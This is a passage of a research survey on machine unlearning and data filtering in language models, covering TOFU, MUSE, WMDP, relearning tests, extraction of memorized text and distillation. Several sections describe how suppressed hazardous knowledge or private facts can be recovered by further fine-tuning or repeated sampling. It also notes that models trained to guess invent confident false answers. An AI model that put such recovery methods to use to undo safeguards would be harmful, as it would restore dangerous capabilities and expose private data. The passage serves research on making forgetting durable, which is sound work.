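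In a real model these logits all depend on the same weights and cannot move independently, so the arithmetic is only a guide. Li and colleagues tested it on TOFU. They sampled a range of answers from the original model, grouped them by probability, and tracked each group during unlearning. At first, both gradient ascent and NPO made the most probable alternatives more likely, and these were also the closest in meaning to the answers targeted for removal. Gradient ascent eventually damaged the model so badly that these alternatives became unlikely too, whereas under NPO they stayed likely. In one case NPO cut the probability of a sentence about an author writing in English from 0.98 to 0.06, and the model then generated "She mainly writes in English."

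The order of training matters here too. Yu and colleagues taught a model two differently worded harmful replies to each of 40 unsafe prompts, along with a refusal, in six different orders. Then they unlearned one of the harmful wordings. In four of the orders only that wording became unlikely, and in the other two both did. The unlearning method was the same each time, so the method alone did not determine whether the other harmful wording also became unlikely.

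To fix this, Li and colleagues penalize the model's own most confident answers as well as the original target. This improved on NPO in most of their TOFU comparisons, and it makes sense when the alternatives are paraphrases. But if B is a different wrong answer, the same problem recurs with the next answer. In the example, deleting both A and B leaves C at 0.8 and "don't know" at 0.2.

### The missing target

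The example illustrates a general argument against using suppression to make a model honest:

1. Suppression requires only that certain outputs become unlikely.
2. Many different distributions over outputs meet that requirement.
3. Honest or calibrated behavior is one particular distribution.
4. So meeting the requirement does not select honest or calibrated behavior.

The first premise is true by definition and describes common practice fairly well. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning methods, counts a method as effective if the model's output differs substantially from the undesirable response, and doesn't specify what the model should output instead. A retain set adds requirements, but only for other prompts. It could include examples of the model saying it doesn't know, but then the developer would be supplying a target response.

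For the second premise, suppose the developer requires A to have a probability of at most 0.02. The model after five gradient steps meets this limit, as do a model that outputs "don't know" 98% of the time and a model that produces gibberish.

The third premise is slightly too strong. A model can admit ignorance in many ways, so honest behavior is a small family of distributions, and which family depends on the model. If B has a 20% chance of being right, a calibrated model that gives B must express about 20% confidence. A limit on A contains no information about how often B is right.

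Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, make a closely related argument about the retraining baseline. They treat existing methods as assigning stand-in targets, such as a refusal or an even spread over all answers, and point out that each is correct only if the retrained model would behave that way. They also calculate the minimum error. Suppose the retrained model would give a set of answers total probability ρ, perhaps because other documents support them, and suppression holds that total to α or less, where α is smaller than ρ. Then the unlearned distribution p_U differs from the retrained distribution p_R by at least

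TV(p_R, p_U) ≥ ρ − α

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of answers. If retraining would leave the probability of answer A at 0.30 and suppression lowers it to 0.01, the distance is at least 0.29. Suppressing fewer answers avoids this error, but the model can then still output paraphrases of the suppressed ones.

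The paper's method estimates how much the forget set contributed to each answer's probability and subtracts that amount. The estimate comes from two small assistant models, one trained on the forget set and similar retained examples, the other on the similar retained examples alone. The method had the best overall score in five of six main TOFU settings. It replaces the fixed stand-in with an estimate of the right distribution, as the argument requires if the goal is strict unlearning. It would not necessarily produce an honest model, because the retrained model may also guess.

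### When suppression may be enough

Suppression can produce honest behavior even though it does not select for it. If honest behavior is already the model's most likely response after the bad one, suppressing the bad one may be enough. In the example, if B and "don't know" swap starting probabilities, the same five steps raise the probability of "don't know" from 0.20 to 0.908.

Zhu and colleagues provide the best evidence for this objection. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems only by penalizing its wrong answers. Its first-attempt accuracy on the test problems rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to the 76.6% it reached with a standard method that also rewards right answers. The original model could already solve 96.9% of the test problems when given 256 attempts, and training with penalties alone left that figure unchanged. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the training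 refined existing knowledge and added little new knowledge.

Other work finds limits to lowering the probability of wrong answers. *ExPO* (2025) concludes that this is not effective on its own unless the model already gives correct outputs a high probability. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that training on only right or only wrong answers harms reasoning, and that the harm increases as training continues. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the effects of raising the probability of good responses and lowering that of bad ones in a common form of preference training. Raising good responses accounted for most of the model's movement toward its training targets. Lowering bad ones had no clear effect of that kind on familiar examples, though it did shape behavior on unfamiliar ones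 later in training.

Zhu and colleagues also departed from ordinary unlearning by drawing new answers from the model throughout training and checking every one. If the model moved from wrong answer A to wrong answer B, it then received a penalty for B. Only correct answers avoided a penalty, so the checker in effect defined a target by ruling out everything else. A fixed forget set that contains only A cannot define a target this way because it does not penalize B.

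The same method works less well for honesty. If a checker only penalizes wrong answers, a model can avoid every penalty by saying "I don't know" to every question. To prevent that, the developer has to reward right answers or penalize needless abstention, which again requires a target.

Whether suppression will be enough to fix a fault depends largely on what the model would do instead. A developer can estimate this before training by sampling many responses, discarding the bad ones and looking at what remains. By this check, suppression looks more promising for sycophancy than for invented birthdays, because the model's next most likely response may be the right answer in the first case and another invented date in the second.

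## Forgetting memorized text and private facts

Suppression looks even more promising for a leaked phone number, because almost any other output is acceptable. The model already responds in some way to questions about people it has never read about, so it needs no new skill.

A memorized passage or private fact also has clear limits, and a developer may be able to find the pages that contain it. If forgetting fails on these targets, it is unlikely to work on less clearly defined ones.

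### What makes a model memorize

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) loosely defines a passage as memorized when training leads a model to give that exact passage an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the passage. A model can memorize text that no prompt reliably extracts.

No model has room to memorize everything. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. They estimated that the models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. If that figure held for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, it could store about 115 billion bits, or 0.02 bits for each token of its pretraining text, which is too little to keep a copy of most of that text.

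How often a text is repeated in training strongly affects whether a model memorizes it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that memorization grows log-linearly with the number of copies in the training data, the size of the model and the length of the prompt, so each doubling of any one of these adds roughly the same amount for that factor. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a model with a billion weights needed about 64 exposures to reproduce much of a passage, and larger models needed fewer.

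In ordinary training data, it is hard to tell whether a model recites a sentence because it saw it often or because the sentence is simple. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) addressed this by inserting book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining text and randomly choosing how often each appeared, from never to 256 times. Memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus. For example, a model better memorizes a password that appears once in a small corpus than one that appears once in a large corpus. Models could also forget inserted text that stopped appearing partway through training, so developers can reduce the need for unlearning by placing sensitive data early in training.

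This makes privacy requests awkward to handle. A model is most likely to have memorized a phone number that many directories have copied, and the sources of such a number are the hardest to list in full.

### Telling memorization from a good guess

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a common test in which a model is given 50 tokens of a training passage and checked for whether it produces the next 50 exactly. One attempt may not be enough, because repeated sampling can recover text that does not appear in the model's most likely answer, according to *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026).

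The opposite mistake is to count a lucky guess as memorization. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages. The model correctly completed the next ten tokens for 7.5% of passages it had trained on, but also for about 1.8% of comparable passages it had not. So roughly 24% of the apparent extractions show only that the text was predictable.

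Their remedy is to score each suspect passage s, usually by how probable the model finds it, and compare it with N similar passages from outside the training data:

p̂(s) = (1 + number of outside passages scoring at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

If a passage outscores all of 999 outside passages, p̂ is 0.001, and predictability is an unlikely explanation for its score. The comparison is easier for a phone number than for prose. Even if a model can guess the area code, there are ten million possibilities for the other seven digits, so it should almost never get them right by chance.

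The same method shows how much text a model can store without outputting it. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on books and counted a 50-token ending as memorized if its probability was above a threshold, which ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ depending on the book. Nobody could sample often enough to see an ending that rare. Failing to output a text is therefore weak evidence that a model has forgotten it, although the person who asked for the text to be forgotten may only want it not to appear.

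### Invented authors and real books

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) designed *TOFU* as a test in which they knew the only source of every fact. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned models on the result. The models must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of these invented authors, who stand in for private individuals mentioned in only one article. A retraining baseline takes little compute here because only the fine-tuning needs repeating.

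To compare the unlearned model with that baseline, they calculate a truth ratio for each forgotten question:

R = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded right answer

R uses probabilities adjusted for the length of the answer. A model that has learned the answer has a low R. A statistical test compares the two models' R values, and its p-value measures the quality of forgetting. A p-value below 0.05 means the two sets of values differ significantly.

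None of the four methods tested did well. With two authors to forget, Llama-2-7B never scored above 0.01. With more authors, some methods scored higher but ruined the model. In one run with ten authors to forget, scores fell sharply on the invented authors the model was meant to remember, fell less on real authors, and barely changed on general knowledge.

Results improved within months. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a score of 0.99 when the model had two authors to forget, but that set has only 40 questions, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) still describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for language models.

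*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods on models with 7 billion weights, using real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. The table gives some of the results for the news articles. Scores measure overlap with the correct text, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | Reciting forgotten articles | Answering questions about them | Answering questions about retained articles |
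|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the forgotten articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| "Who's Harry Potter" | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 |

("Who's Harry Potter" estimates how further training on the forget set would shift the model's predictions, then shifts them the other way.)

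The retrained model still scores 33.1 on questions about articles it never saw, so a score of zero is a sign of damage. NPO with retain-set training almost completely stopped the model from reciting the articles but left most of its answers about them intact. On the Harry Potter books, the "Who's Harry Potter" method similarly cut the recitation score from 99.8 to 18.0, close to the retrained model's 14.3, but lowered the score on questions about the books only from 59.4 to 55.7. That result might satisfy a publisher worried about copying, but it would not satisfy a person worried about privacy.

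Lee and colleagues also checked whether an outsider could tell that the forgotten text had been in the training data. If everyone in a dataset has the same disease, for example, learning that a patient's record was in it reveals the patient's diagnosis. An outsider can infer this if the model gives the record an unusually high probability or an unusually low one, so pushing a text's probability as low as possible is the wrong goal for this purpose. On the news articles, only plain gradient ascent came close to passing this test, and it had left the model useless.

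Developers would also keep receiving removal requests. In the same tests, models lost more of their usefulness as the forget set grew and as one request followed another.

### Whether the facts come back

TOFU and MUSE mostly test a model's outputs, so a model could pass while still storing a fact it no longer outputs. Relearning tests train the unlearned model a little further to check whether the fact returns. But if that training includes the forgotten facts, it may teach them again.

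*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids the problem by using facts that reveal nothing about one another. For example, learning that Juan Carlos became king of Spain in 1975 does not help anyone guess that Pac-Man came out in 1980. Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn a set of these facts, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157. If the model gets those 157 right, the unlearning must not have removed them.

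Their standard for real removal is exact. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method. Removal is complete if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way.

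They applied three methods to Llama 3 8B: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, questions from academic subjects, and a filtered set of questions on hazardous topics. The result was a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the 157 facts after retraining / accuracy of the original model on them after the same retraining

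For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method that left the model's other knowledge largely intact, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts instead of removing them. With RMU, accuracy on the event dates recovered even after unlearning strong enough to do serious damage elsewhere.

The fourth dataset, which paired random names with random birth years, gave a different result. The researchers first had to teach the model these facts by fine-tuning. An early version of the paper reported that the facts could also be recovered. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once with different birth years. Once they fixed the dataset, recovery rates fell below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, but stayed high for RMU.

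A rate of 35% probably means almost no recovery. The questions had four options, so guessing gives 25%, and a model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining.

The test can probably also detect hidden birthdays. In a separate experiment, Deeb and Roger hid some by teaching them to the first half of the model's layers and then applying unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. The test could still miss facts that a method hides one by one in different parts of the model, so a low recovery rate is good evidence of removal but not proof.

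### Isolated facts and connected facts

One explanation is that forgetting works on isolated facts but fails on connected ones. A random birthday is unrelated to anything else the model has learned, whereas a coronation date appears in histories, biographies and old newspapers. But the model also learned the birthdays later, in a short round of fine-tuning at the end. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse.

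The event dates give their suspicion some support. Knowing the exact year of one event is little help in predicting the year of another, so these facts were also fairly isolated, yet they came back. But this is a single dataset of fine-tuned facts, and it can't separate the two explanations. A better experiment would scatter invented birthdays through the pretraining text and then try to remove them from the model. Wei, Godbole and colleagues released models that make this possible, since the biographies they inserted include birthdays.

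If timing is the explanation, TOFU and MUSE may be too easy, because both use fine-tuning to add the material that the model must later forget. Success on them would then be weak evidence that a method can remove a phone number learned in pretraining.

More recent work shows that connections affect forgetting even when timing is held constant. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on the same facts about fictional people but varied how the text presented them. Facts were harder to remove if the training text stated them in three wordings instead of one, or if they shared a passage with facts the model had to keep. They were easier to remove if the developer wanted to remove the whole passage, or if each fact had its own sentence.

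This works better for a person who wants everything about them removed than for one who wants only a home address removed from a biography. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers separate such material before training, which is practical for a company's own customer records but much less practical for text from the web.

### Facts that follow from other facts

A model can also lose a fact and still have enough information to work it out. If it has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but knows that the mountain has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters, the deletion has achieved little. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, measured how often this happens. They had two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, unlearn 200 real-world facts each, then questioned them about related facts up to three steps away. Another model, acting as a judge, rated from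 0 to 5 how strongly the surviving facts supported the deleted one. The effectiveness of unlearning is the average of

(rating before − rating after) / rating before

Taking related facts into account lowered the measured effectiveness of forgetting by at least 20% in most cases and by more than 30% in over half of them. In one case, a model no longer gave a confident answer about whether B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties and identified that company as the owner of Brookfield Place.

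That inference is plausible but far from certain, and the scores depend on how the judge rates such cases. The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students on a sample of 50 facts. The general problem does not depend on the exact percentages, and it is hard to avoid. Wei, Niu and colleagues found that methods that preserved knowledge near the deleted fact usually preserved the supporting facts too, and that methods that destroyed the supporting facts also damaged much of the other knowledge nearby.

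Whether this inference counts as a failure depends on the goal. If the supporting facts come from documents that nobody asked to delete, a retrained model could make the same inference, so the unlearned model may still meet the strict standard. But the person who wanted the fact kept private would gain little either way. As with hazardous protocols, the developer must then remove harmless facts too or accept an incomplete deletion. A random phone number is a good candidate for forgetting partly because almost nothing else implies it, whereas an employer or a medical condition is much easier to infer.

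### Copies outside the weights and damage inside them

Many assistants also search documents, keep notes on past conversations and store recent results for reuse. Xu and colleagues point out that a phone number may survive in any of these places after a developer removes it from the weights, and the assistant can then look it up and repeat it. An administrator can delete an entry from these stores, but has to find every copy, including summaries and search indexes derived from the original, and make sure a later update does not restore it. An operator may also have no control over other companies' copies.

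The main drawback of removing knowledge from a model's weights is damage to other knowledge. TOFU found the most damage in subjects close to the forgotten authors, which suggests testing related subjects first. But *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing one person or organization can also damage what a model knows about others whose internal representations overlap with it, even when they have no obvious connection. The model often still answers fluently but wrongly. A developer who checks only that the requested name is gone will not notice this damage, and a retain set built from related topics may not protect the knowledge at risk.

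## Forgetting hazardous knowledge or never learning it

Hazardous biology is a whole domain of knowledge, unlike a single fact such as a phone number, and the many papers that teach it also teach legitimate science. For example, some of the knowledge needed to make a vaccine is also useful for developing a biological weapon. A developer who wants a model without the hazardous knowledge can train it on everything and try to remove that knowledge afterward, or leave the relevant documents out of the training data from the start.

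The result must be more durable if the model's weights are public. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen what users ask and what the model answers. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download this "open-weight" model and train it further, and the company cannot recall the copies.

### Measuring hazardous knowledge by proxy

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual test for this kind of removal, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The original version has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, though later users count 3,668. Experts wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000.

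A public list of dangerous questions would help attackers. The public questions therefore cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, lies close to it or is one component of it. To check that this proxy works, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

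They take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may know many facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan.

Li and colleagues also tried to remove the knowledge, using a forerunner of RMU. The score of Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, but only from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. Despite the small drop in its MMLU average, the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

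### What a score near 25% means

Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should get about 25% by guessing. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

k + (1 − k)/4

By this formula, Zephyr's k fell from 54% to about 6%. But the formula assumes that a model answers correctly whenever its weights contain the answer, which may not hold after unlearning. RMU trains a model to produce a meaningless internal state when given hazardous text, so its multiple-choice answers could be almost random even if the facts are still in its weights.

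In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama model with 8 billion weights the relearning test, which retrains a model on some forgotten facts and then tests it on others. The model scored 65.6% on WMDP questions originally, 29.9% after RMU and 64.9% after the relearning test, so RMU had left nearly all the knowledge in place. Their own method, which concentrates on the layers that seem to hold most of the unwanted knowledge, did better, with relearning raising the score from 29.2% to only 38.8%. On Zephyr, relearning raised the score from 23.6% to 42.7%, so even this method left a good deal of the knowledge behind.

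High scores can also mislead. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model could score well above chance without knowing any biology. Accuracy on WMDP is still a common measure of forgetting, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* used it in November 2026.

### Leaving the documents out

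*Deep Ignorance* mainly tests the other approach, in which the model never reads the hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from general web text and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more instructional and specialist material.

The filter has two stages. A program first checks every document against a list of suspect terms and keeps those with fewer than two matches. This clears about 92% of the documents with very little compute. A small language model, trained partly on examples labeled by experts, then classifies the rest and discards those that seem to contain hazardous knowledge and not just ordinary biology. The whole process takes less than 1% of the compute used for training.

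The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The stronger one skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The weaker one did the same for the first 500 billion tokens but used both stages for the last 50 billion, so that harmless science flagged by the word list could be kept.

To reduce the effect of guessing tricks, O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options together, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but not as badly as models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The researchers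 observed no loss in abilities unrelated to biology.

Filtering had a much clearer advantage when the models were trained further on text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with post-training safeguards. The filtered models' scores also stayed the same after fine-tuning on unrelated text, which matters because companies routinely adapt open-weight models to their own documents.

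Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of these models' pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it is not much in absolute terms either, and suggest that an attacker's main difficulty might be obtaining good data.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, because they could understand the facts in it even though they hadn't learned them in training. Circuit breaking made models worse at this, so the two methods complement each other, although no combination withstood every attack. A company that keeps its weights private may even find it useful that a filtered model can work from supplied text, since the company could give trusted researchers a model connected to a restricted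 library.

### Teaching false biology

If keeping a model ignorant of hazardous knowledge helps, teaching it false beliefs might help more. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite a collection of biology papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other changed the text drastically and repeatedly brought in high-school cell biology. They then mixed these documents into the last phase of training.

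O'Brien and colleagues found no compelling evidence that training on false documents improved on filtering. The documents seemed to slow later learning slightly, but they often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the style of the subject to guess better. Claude also rewrote each document separately, so the errors probably did not form a consistent false account that a model could learn.

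The experiment is a form of target-based training, with false biology as the target. A developer can easily specify one false capital for France, but a false version of a whole science has to be consistent across thousands of documents.

### How far the result generalizes

O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models soon after scores on the WMDP biology questions passed 50%, so the models were weaker than others of their size. The researchers also tested only one domain and did not turn the models into chat assistants.

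Anthropic ran a similar experiment on its own models, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general knowledge, code or prose. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above 25%, the score expected from guessing. The drop is small, at 2.9 percentage points, and the baseline was not far above guessing. They had not yet tested whether the reduction lasts through further training.

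Chen and colleagues also found it hard to choose which documents to filter out. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents needed too much compute to run on everything, so they tried it as a second check on documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. The model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without any filter. The researchers suggest this happened because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

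Some companies already filter their training data, but they say little about it. OpenAI said it filtered "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" from the pretraining data of an open-weight model (Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, a researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that such companies are "incredibly secretive". Filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

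### Filtering words instead of documents

Deleting whole documents from the training data removes some harmless text and leaves some hazardous text behind. An article on greenhouse farming may contain one sentence about disease, and a filter has to keep or discard the whole article. Models can also learn from small amounts of text. GPT-2, an early model trained on English pages, picked up some French from short quotations in them.

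Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that example and filter individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. A classifier labeled each token in context, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version, the model received the medical tokens as input but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

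When placeholders replaced the filtered tokens in the training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Rathi and Radford call this a 7,000-fold compute slowdown. Filtering whole documents produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and just as well in other subjects.

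The 7,000-fold figure measures how little medicine the model learned in pretraining, not how much more training it would need to learn medicine later. In a separate test of later training, the largest model with placeholders needed about 13 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU to catch up with the unfiltered model.

### Ignorance without "I don't know"

The filtered models gave false answers to medical questions instead of indicating that they lacked medical knowledge. One wrote that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and another gave a fluent but false account of what dry lips can mean. Filtering had removed the stored content but had not given the models the ability to abstain.

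Rathi and Radford then tried to teach that ability by training the models to refuse consumer health questions and answer ordinary requests normally. They tested the models on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and did not noticeably refuse more of the ordinary ones, even though recognizing a medical question might seem to require some medical knowledge. Models trained on filtered data can therefore still be aligned in the filtered domain, at least in the simple sense of learning which questions to refuse.

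The result depended on how the data was filtered. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model succeeded because it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This would also explain why they found that filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could probably teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but not to refuse questions about one branch of medicine while answering those about another.

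### Copying a model into fresh weights

Filtering training data can't remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. Distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher), is an intermediate option between unlearning and retraining. Developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, begin with an experiment that distinguishes what a model does from what its weights contain. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two models' outputs were almost identical, including on Korean text. They trained a third model, which started from random weights, to imitate the English-only one in the same way.

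All three models now behaved alike. But when Lee and colleagues trained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same rate. The same happened with multiplication and division. A model can match the behavior of the retraining baseline almost perfectly and still keep much of what it was supposed to forget.

The practical method follows from this. A developer suppresses the unwanted knowledge in the usual way, then has a student with random weights imitate the result. The student learns what the teacher does and does not inherit the weights in which the hidden knowledge remains. Lee and colleagues also describe a cheaper version, which damages the old weights instead of discarding them:

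θ_new = (1 − α)θ_old + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets the fraction of the old weights removed from the student's starting point, from none at 0 to all at 1. The student then learns to imitate the undamaged model. More damage made the forgetting more durable, but the repair took more compute. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute needed for that retraining. This approach also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

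Distillation worked less well on WMDP. It made the forgetting more durable in Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, but the model's MMLU score fell by nearly 5% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between durable forgetting and MMLU score. Lee and colleagues think they trained the student model on too little text, an amount equal to 0.015% of the original corpus.

In the personal essay *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one of the researchers suspects that there may be no way to remove an ability both durably and with little compute. The reason given is that abilities share weights, so removing one means rebuilding much of what the others depend on. The researcher allows that suppression may be enough against weaker threats.

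### Knowledge in a removable part

Filtering and distillation both produce a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge for every user, including virologists who need it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) instead add a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. Text on virology mainly trains the virology module, which a developer can switch off for the public and leave on for approved users. With the module off, the model behaved much like one trained on filtered data. In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, larger models lost more of the removed subject relative to an unfiltered model, while losses on other subjects stayed small.

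The approach may also handle labeling mistakes better than filtering, which leaves any article it misses in the training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) set aside some of a model's weights for biology. Training on an unlabeled biology article still mostly changed those weights, probably because they were already the most useful for predicting its text.

### How much protection ignorance gives

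So far, never learning something has looked more durable than suppressing it afterward, but suppression can also last if it begins early enough. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data, then used some of them for gradient ascent, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary ones. To reach an unfiltered model's level on medical text, their largest model, with about a billion weights, needed more than 20 times as much further training as a model trained only on the filtered data. It predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, though its predictions of biology text worsened somewhat more.

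The effects of gradient ascent usually wear off quickly when a developer applies it to a finished model, which already has the hazardous knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi's models had little chance to acquire that knowledge, so the timing of gradient ascent may matter more than the method itself.

Filtering out hazardous data also protects less if the data are easy to get. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Excluding viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left their other abilities largely intact, and the effect grew with model size. But someone with the excluded data and a modest computing budget could undo it.

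In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues objected in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the absence of information from a model does not by itself guarantee that the model will be slow to learn it. This seems right, because measuring what a model knows does not measure how fast it learns. Someone who has never studied chemistry may still pick it up quickly.

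The objection is about guarantees, however, and does not imply that filtered models still contain the missing knowledge. Rosati and colleagues also tested the models from *Deep Ignorance*, and their results cast doubt on whether missing knowledge alone explains the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured. But those tests lasted only a few hundred steps, compared with 10,000 in the original study. A developer who publishes a well-filtered model has good reason to believe that it lacks the knowledge, but needs separate tests to find out how long that will last.

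## Why many invented answers have no stored error behind them

The filtered model that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria probably filled a gap in its knowledge with something plausible, rather than learning the error from a bad medical page. Many hallucinations arise this way, so a developer who looks for a false document to delete will often find none.

### Where false answers come from

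Some false answers do come from false training text, such as those that repeat popular misconceptions. OpenAI classifies these errors as "garbage in, garbage out". For these errors, there is false text to delete.

A model may also lack an arbitrary fact, one that no rule or pattern determines, such as a stranger's birthday. Either the date never appeared in the training text, or it appeared too rarely for the model to learn it. The problem is a missing fact, so a developer has nothing to delete.

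Letter counting fails for a different reason. Models receive text as tokens, so DEEPSEEK arrives as something like D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. OpenAI found that DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. If R1 and the older DeepSeek-V3 trained on similar text, the text was not the problem. Kalai and colleagues give a simpler example from the 1980s and 1990s, when many language models predicted each word from only the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of" to predict the next words, so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much correct text it trains on.

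Training can also reward guessing, and a habit that comes from a scoring rule leaves no documents to delete.

These causes can combine. When a model invents a birthday, the missing fact explains why it doesn't know the date, and the habit of guessing helps explain why it gives one anyway. OpenAI adds two more causes that don't require a stored falsehood: questions unlike anything in training, and problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time, such as decrypting a message without the key.

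### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues show why pretraining produces errors even when every training document is true. They start with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid, which is in some sense easier than generating a true statement.

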